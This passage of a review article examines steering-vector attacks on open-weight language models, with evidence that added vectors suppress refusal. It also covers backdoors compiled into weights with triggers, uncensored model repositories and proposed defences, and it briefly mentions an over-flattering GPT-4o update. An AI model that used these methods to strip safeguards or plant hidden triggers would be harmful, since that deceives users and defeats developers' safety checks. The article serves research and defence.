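A refusal direction alone can't easily explain even the lower range. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors up to twice as long as the model's average activation. Even the longest would typically shift the activation along the refusal direction by only about 3% of the activation's length, and half the time the shift would be towards refusal. A forum post about the finding, *Rogue Scalpel*, notes that real activations are not spread evenly over all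 directions, so this calculation is only rough. Still, it suggests that a large disturbance can weaken refusal by itself.

Wang and Shu found larger effects, with the share of AdvBench answers without a refusal rising by 27 to 80 percentage points. But the two studies used different models and very different judges. Wang and Shu's phrase matching counts a garbled answer as a success, whereas Korznikov and colleagues counted it as a failure, so some of the difference may come from scoring. A fair comparison would use random vectors of the same length on Llama 2 and Vicuna, with one judge for both. Without that test, we can't tell whether disturbance accounts for a modest or a substantial part of the original effect, though it probably doesn't explain Vicuna's fall to nine refusals in 520.

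### Side effects of harmless steering

Random vectors have little practical use, but developers steer models for ordinary purposes. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the safety of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in the answer letter. They then gave the steered models JailbreakBench's harmful requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses.

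Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points with the plain requests, but often by more than 30 points with the templates. Across all tests, the changes ranged from a decrease of 50 points to an increase of 57. The rate did not always move in the direction the trait would suggest. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models refuse more questions, including harmless ones.

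The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction did predict the change. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed away from refusal made the jailbreaks more successful, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. These figures come only from the template with the clearer effect of the two. The p-value reported for the smallest model also implies that each correlation is based on only nine vectors.

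Li and colleagues then removed the part of each steering vector v that lies along the refusal direction r, a vector of length one:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

In the toy model from earlier, the steering vector was (3,−1). If refusal were the direction (1,0), removing that component would leave (0,−1), which has no effect on refusal at that layer. In the five larger models, the removal reduced the average effect of steering on attack success by only about 15% to 25%. So the refusal direction predicts the harm well but causes only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the vector affects other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. The published abstract of *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* therefore refers to a refusal "subspace", which can have several dimensions.

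Reversing a vector can also help show whether it suppresses refusal or merely disturbs the model. If it suppresses refusal, its reverse should strengthen refusal, while a disturbance should do damage in both directions. Li and Kasneci steered three models both ways and combined the steering with several jailbreaks. With AutoDAN, an automated search for hostile prompts, their strongest steering raised attack success on Qwen2.5-7B by 19.6 points in one direction and lowered it by 17.1 in the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rose in both directions, by 29.9 and 23.6 points. The Qwen result fits suppressed refusal and the Llama result fits disturbance, so the explanation may differ between models.

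Xiong and colleagues studied two vectors that a developer might want to use. One makes a model more compliant with harmless instructions. On Llama-3-8B it reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This side effect is unsurprising, because they made the vector by reversing a refusal vector.

Their other vector makes a model write in JSON, a structured data format. It is a better test because it has no obvious connection with safety. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. It also raised the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 77% to 88.75%.

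Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. If the answer begins with a curly bracket instead of "I cannot", the model tends to continue without refusing. Choice prompts, which ask for a letter, may have a similar effect. *BackdoorLLM*'s figures only partly fit this explanation. The unsteered Llama models refused about equally often in both formats, so asking for a letter weakened refusal only when the model was also steered. The title of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the letter format can suppress refusal by itself.

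### Can developers steer without the safety cost?

Li and Kasneci tried to remove the harmful part of a steering vector without assuming it lies along the known refusal direction. For each vector, they trained a single direction to remove so that the steered model would refuse harmful requests, keep the intended trait and still answer harmless questions. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over three traits and seven scenarios (the plain request and six jailbreaks).

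| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept most of the intended effect, averaging between 88% and 113% of the original depending on the model. Refusals of harmless but risky-sounding questions rose by at most about four points compared with ordinary steering. The improvement also carried over to three jailbreaks not used in training. On both Qwen models, attack success fell below its level without steering, so the corrected vectors must make these models somewhat more cautious.

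Li and Kasneci selected the three traits because steering affects them strongly, and each vector needed its own training. When they averaged the trained directions and removed that average from a new sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Their method helps developers steer safely but does not stop an attacker, who would leave the harmful part in.

### Can steering cause broader misalignment?

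Most of this evidence concerns refusal. Research on emergent misalignment gives some support to Wang and Shu's broader idea that a vector can carry misalignment itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code and measured how this changed their activations on identical prompts. They then added the average change to the original models' activations.

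On Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0% to 23% on the StrongREJECT requests and to 35% on another set, HEx-PHI. The shares were lower for the model that had actually undergone the training, at 20% and 29%. The share rose in all six models tested. Vectors from secure training produced no comparable increase, which is hard to explain if the rise came only from disturbing the model.

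The scoring excluded incoherent answers. As Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength in one series of tests, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37%, then fell to zero. It fell because the model had become incoherent, not because it had become safe again. At the highest strength, only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

The two benchmarks consist of harmful requests, however, so a model can score badly on them just by refusing less. Earlier work on emergent misalignment used open-ended questions to distinguish broader misalignment from a weaker tendency to refuse, because a misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for help with a crime. Cao and colleagues show that a vector from insecure code makes models give more harmful answers, but their main results don't show how much of this comes from a change in the models' wider behaviour and how much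 from refusing less.

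## What does the attack mean for models with public weights?

Wang and Shu consider an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, adds a steering vector and offers the result to others through a web application, a programming interface or a model-sharing site. The attacker has full white-box access but can't afford to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), and wants a method that works on any prompt. The users don't know about the vector. They ask ordinary questions and get answers that are less truthful, more toxic or more biased than the original model's.

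The victim of this attack is the model's user, whereas usually the user is the one who breaks the safety training. This suits some of the attack's four targets better than others. Someone who wants help with a crime can steer a private copy of the model without deceiving anybody. A hidden vector makes more sense for spreading falsehoods or prejudice, or for embarrassing a company by making its chatbot insult customers. But the original experiments gave weaker results on truthfulness and bias than on refusal.

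### Cost and delivery

The least convincing part of the scenario is that the attacker can't afford to fine-tune the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of training steps. The assumption was already doubtful in 2023. As evidence that fine-tuning is expensive, Wang and Shu cite the 2021 paper that introduced a well-known way to make it cheaper. Their attacker would also have to pay for the computers that answer the public's questions, so anyone too poor to fine-tune a small model would struggle to run the service. Steering does have a practical advantage, since the attacker can change or remove the vector at any time without retraining the model.

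Getting the vector to victims is a bigger obstacle, because it isn't part of the original weights, and a person who runs those weights with ordinary software gets the original model. So the attacker must persuade victims to use a service the attacker runs or to install altered software that adds the vector.

On such a service, a steering vector gives an attacker little that simpler methods don't. The operator can add instructions to every conversation on the server or quietly substitute a worse model. Wang and Shu argue that an attack through the prompt needs an extra layer to hide the altered prompt from users, while a steering vector doesn't, but users never see instructions added on the server. Altered software is an older danger, and someone who runs an attacker's code usually faces worse risks than a less truthful chatbot.

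Outside users normally can't carry out the attack on closed models because they lack white-box access. An employee with the right access or a thief who had copied the weights could add a steering vector, but Wang and Shu don't describe either kind of attacker.

### Would the victims notice?

A filter that looks for suspicious prompts will miss the attack, as Wang and Shu point out, because the attack doesn't change the prompt. A company that built its product on the attacker's service could still catch some of the toxic or dangerous answers it produces by filtering the model's output.

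The vector also acts on every input, which makes it easier to find by ordinary testing. Suppose a company sends 100 AdvBench requests to a copy of Vicuna before deploying it. Based on the original freeform results, the untouched model would refuse about 82 and the attacked model about 2. For Llama 2 the numbers would be about 76 and 48, which is still hard to overlook. A loss of truthfulness is harder to notice. Llama 2's combined score for truth and informativeness fell by about 10 points, and in a test of 100 questions, chance alone can easily shift it by 5. To be confident, the tester would need several hundred questions and the original model's score for comparison. Steering can also make a model's answers less useful, which may reveal the attack.

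Someone who casually uses a free web application won't test the model behind it, so the attack is most likely to go unnoticed by such users. A company that evaluates models before using them has a good chance of catching it.

### Is it really a trojan?

A conventional trojan is designed to survive such an evaluation. *BackdoorLLM* defines a backdoored model as one that answers ordinary inputs normally but gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger, such as a rare word, a phrase or a topic, is present. Its experiments include five attacks that plant this behaviour through poisoned training data. On Llama-2-13B, the versions meant to break refusal succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and 10% without it. The untouched model's rate without the trigger was also about 10%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing unusual. On Llama-2-7B, the attacks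 also changed the model's behaviour without the trigger, raising the rate from 21% to 33%.

By that definition, the Trojan Activation Attack is not a trojan. It adds the same vector whatever the user writes, so there is no trigger to find and no normal behaviour to conceal the attack. Wang and Shu write that "arbitrary input prompts" can trigger it, which is equivalent to having no specific trigger. The *BackdoorLLM* team nevertheless includes the attack in its benchmark and lists the vector as the trigger, although users never type a vector. The team also describes attacks of this type as active only when the model reaches specific internal states, but Wang and Shu's formula contains no such condition.

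The name "Trojan" works better in its older sense of something harmful inside a gift that seems trustworthy. An operator could also write software that adds the vector only when a certain word appears, which would make it a trojan in the technical sense too, though Wang and Shu don't test this version.

*BackdoorLLM* rates the practicality of attacks on a model's hidden states as "Low" and that of poisoning training data as "High". This seems right for models shared on a public site. A poisoned model carries its trojan in the weights, so people who download it can unknowingly pass it on, while a separate steering vector is lost when someone copies only the weights.

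### Uncensored models

Thousands of models whose makers have deliberately weakened or removed the safety training are available for download. Unlike in the hidden attack, the makers advertise what they have done.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 redistributions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Most of the redistributions are compressed copies that run on ordinary home computers. To find the models, the team searched the site for telltale words in several languages and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates.

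These are counts of repositories (the project pages that hold the files), and several can contain the same weights. No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models the search missed or how many ordinary ones it wrongly included. The search also left out other sharing sites and private collections. The numbers are good evidence that there are thousands of such repositories, but the exact totals are less reliable.

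10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. GPT-5 sorted the models. The team classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Uncensored chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications.

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. This figure counts labels, and over a different period, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the census. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers or to write malicious code. In early October the company removed a model that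 its maker had marketed for offensive cyber operations, but other models with similar descriptions stayed up. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and not the others.

The people Stokel-Walker interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that handing the results to everyone was different. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards replied that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction helped make this possible, felt "a bit torn".

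Most of these models differ from Wang and Shu's scenario in two ways. First, their makers have changed the weights by editing them, retraining them or merging models, so anyone who downloads the model gets the effect without adding a vector. Second, most users know the model is uncensored, because it is advertised that way. The users most like an unsuspecting victim are those who talk to a chatbot that somebody else built on an uncensored model. 10a Labs found 110 application repositories that mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with a bot without knowing which model it uses.

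Someone may still have used a hidden steering vector, because a search for the word "uncensored" wouldn't find a model whose maker is passing it off as safe. But an attacker who only wants a compliant model can already download one, so they have little reason to build the attack Wang and Shu describe.

### Checking the files

One of the two defences Wang and Shu propose is a model checker, which would make sure that a model is clean and contains no additional files before anyone deploys it. This is a sensible defence against the attack as they describe it. A company is safe from an added vector if it downloads the weights from the original developer, confirms that the files are identical to the published ones and runs them with trusted software. Customers of a remote service can't use the checker because they never see the files.

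Checking for an additional file also fails when the attack is built into the weights. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can write the effect of a steering vector into the weights, where it stays dormant until a trigger appears. Comparing the weights with the developer's would reveal the change, but model-sharing sites host many models that people have changed for good reasons, so the difference alone would not be suspicious.

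Finding a dormant trojan by examining the model is much harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that the US intelligence community began in 2019. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which worked best on smaller models. Others worked backwards from the model to find the trigger, which was more powerful but needed far more computation. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are no longer feasible for large language models, because the possible inputs are so varied, and that no one can yet be certain of having removed a trojan completely. They recommend testing a model's security before deployment, checking where it came from and continuing to monitor it afterwards.

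### Can a model resist an added vector?

The other proposal is to build the defence into the model, so that adding a steering vector disrupts the computation and makes the output meaningless rather than misaligned.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested the related idea of training models to detect steering. They added vectors for 500 concepts, such as a city, to the activations of seven models and trained the models to report that a vector was present and name its concept. Before training, the models almost never detected the vectors. Afterwards the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in training and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean inputs. The weakest, Llama-3-8B, detected 43.3%.

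The trained model detected only vectors similar to those used in training. Among vectors built by other methods, it detected at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors and almost none of the others. It was also supposed to ignore random vectors, and mostly did, although Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals too.

Noticing the vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to steer five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a vector for compliance worked better on the trained Qwen2.5-32B than on the original at every strength they tried. Even without steering, the training had raised that model's compliance from 1% to 23%, so the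 attempted defence damaged the model's safety training.

Part of the explanation is that the original models often produced garbled text under strong steering, which is roughly the behaviour that Wang and Shu hoped to build in. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers to the factual questions were incoherent. The models trained for detection stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer that the vector pointed to, so the training had made them easier to attack.

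The detection training also made some models worse at other tasks. Gemma 2 9B went from solving 82.8% of school mathematics problems to solving 13.0%, although a weaker version of the training kept the detection ability and recovered some of the loss. An attacker with white-box access could also undo the training or hide the model's warnings from users.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) comes closer to the original proposal. Russinovich assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous questions once they have. In seven of the eight models tested, an automated judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of those answers, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. Some answers were still correct, and with enough effort an attacker could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for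 8.3% of the test prompts on one model and for considerably more on some others. The defence also can't protect a model that has already been released, because a clean copy is public. Russinovich trained it against an edit to the weights, so these results don't show that it would work against an added vector.

### Safeguards before release

No method yet makes an open-weight model reliably resistant to tampering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the available techniques as "immature" in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from 30 countries advised on. They note that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has undone attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues, who set out 16 unsolved technical problems in August 2026, found that the developers of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples of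 hostile training, but when other teams test such defences, even the best hold for only several hundred steps.

Both groups see more promise in filtering dangerous material out of the data before a model's first training, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, in one case with less than 1% of the computation used for training. But filtering did not work for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and a model that lacks the knowledge can still use it if someone supplies a document that contains it. Filtering also seems to do little about simple tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse.

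That last limit matters here because the Trojan Activation Attack mostly changes a model's tendencies. Adding a steering vector could still make a model trained on filtered data toxic or stop it from refusing, but the model would have less knowledge of dangerous topics to draw on when it complied.

Developers can at least test how fragile a model is before they release it. Casper and colleagues include steering in the kinds of tampering these tests should cover, but as far as they know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported results from hostile fine-tuning before release. They also suggest releasing models in stages, starting with a limited group, because developers can't take back weights once they are public. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made the closed model GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It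 could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

### Openness and caution

Any argument about safety also has to weigh the benefits of open release. All the steering experiments described so far used models that the researchers could download. Without open weights, outsiders could not have discovered this weakness or checked Wang and Shu's results. Bengio and colleagues also list wider access, transparency and reproducible research as benefits. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more of them.

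The case for caution gets stronger as models improve. A Llama 2 model that no longer refuses can write insults and low-quality spam. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a much more capable open-weight model from 2026, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as Nvidia does on the other side.

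In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release the weights of the most capable models only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and restrict access otherwise. This would have little effect on small models like those that Wang and Shu attacked. It is hard to decide what counts as evidence, because most tests don't yet include tampering and most safeguards fail when they do. The proposal would also need wide support to work. Özcan and colleagues observed in mid-2025 that there was no common standard for such decisions, and one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.
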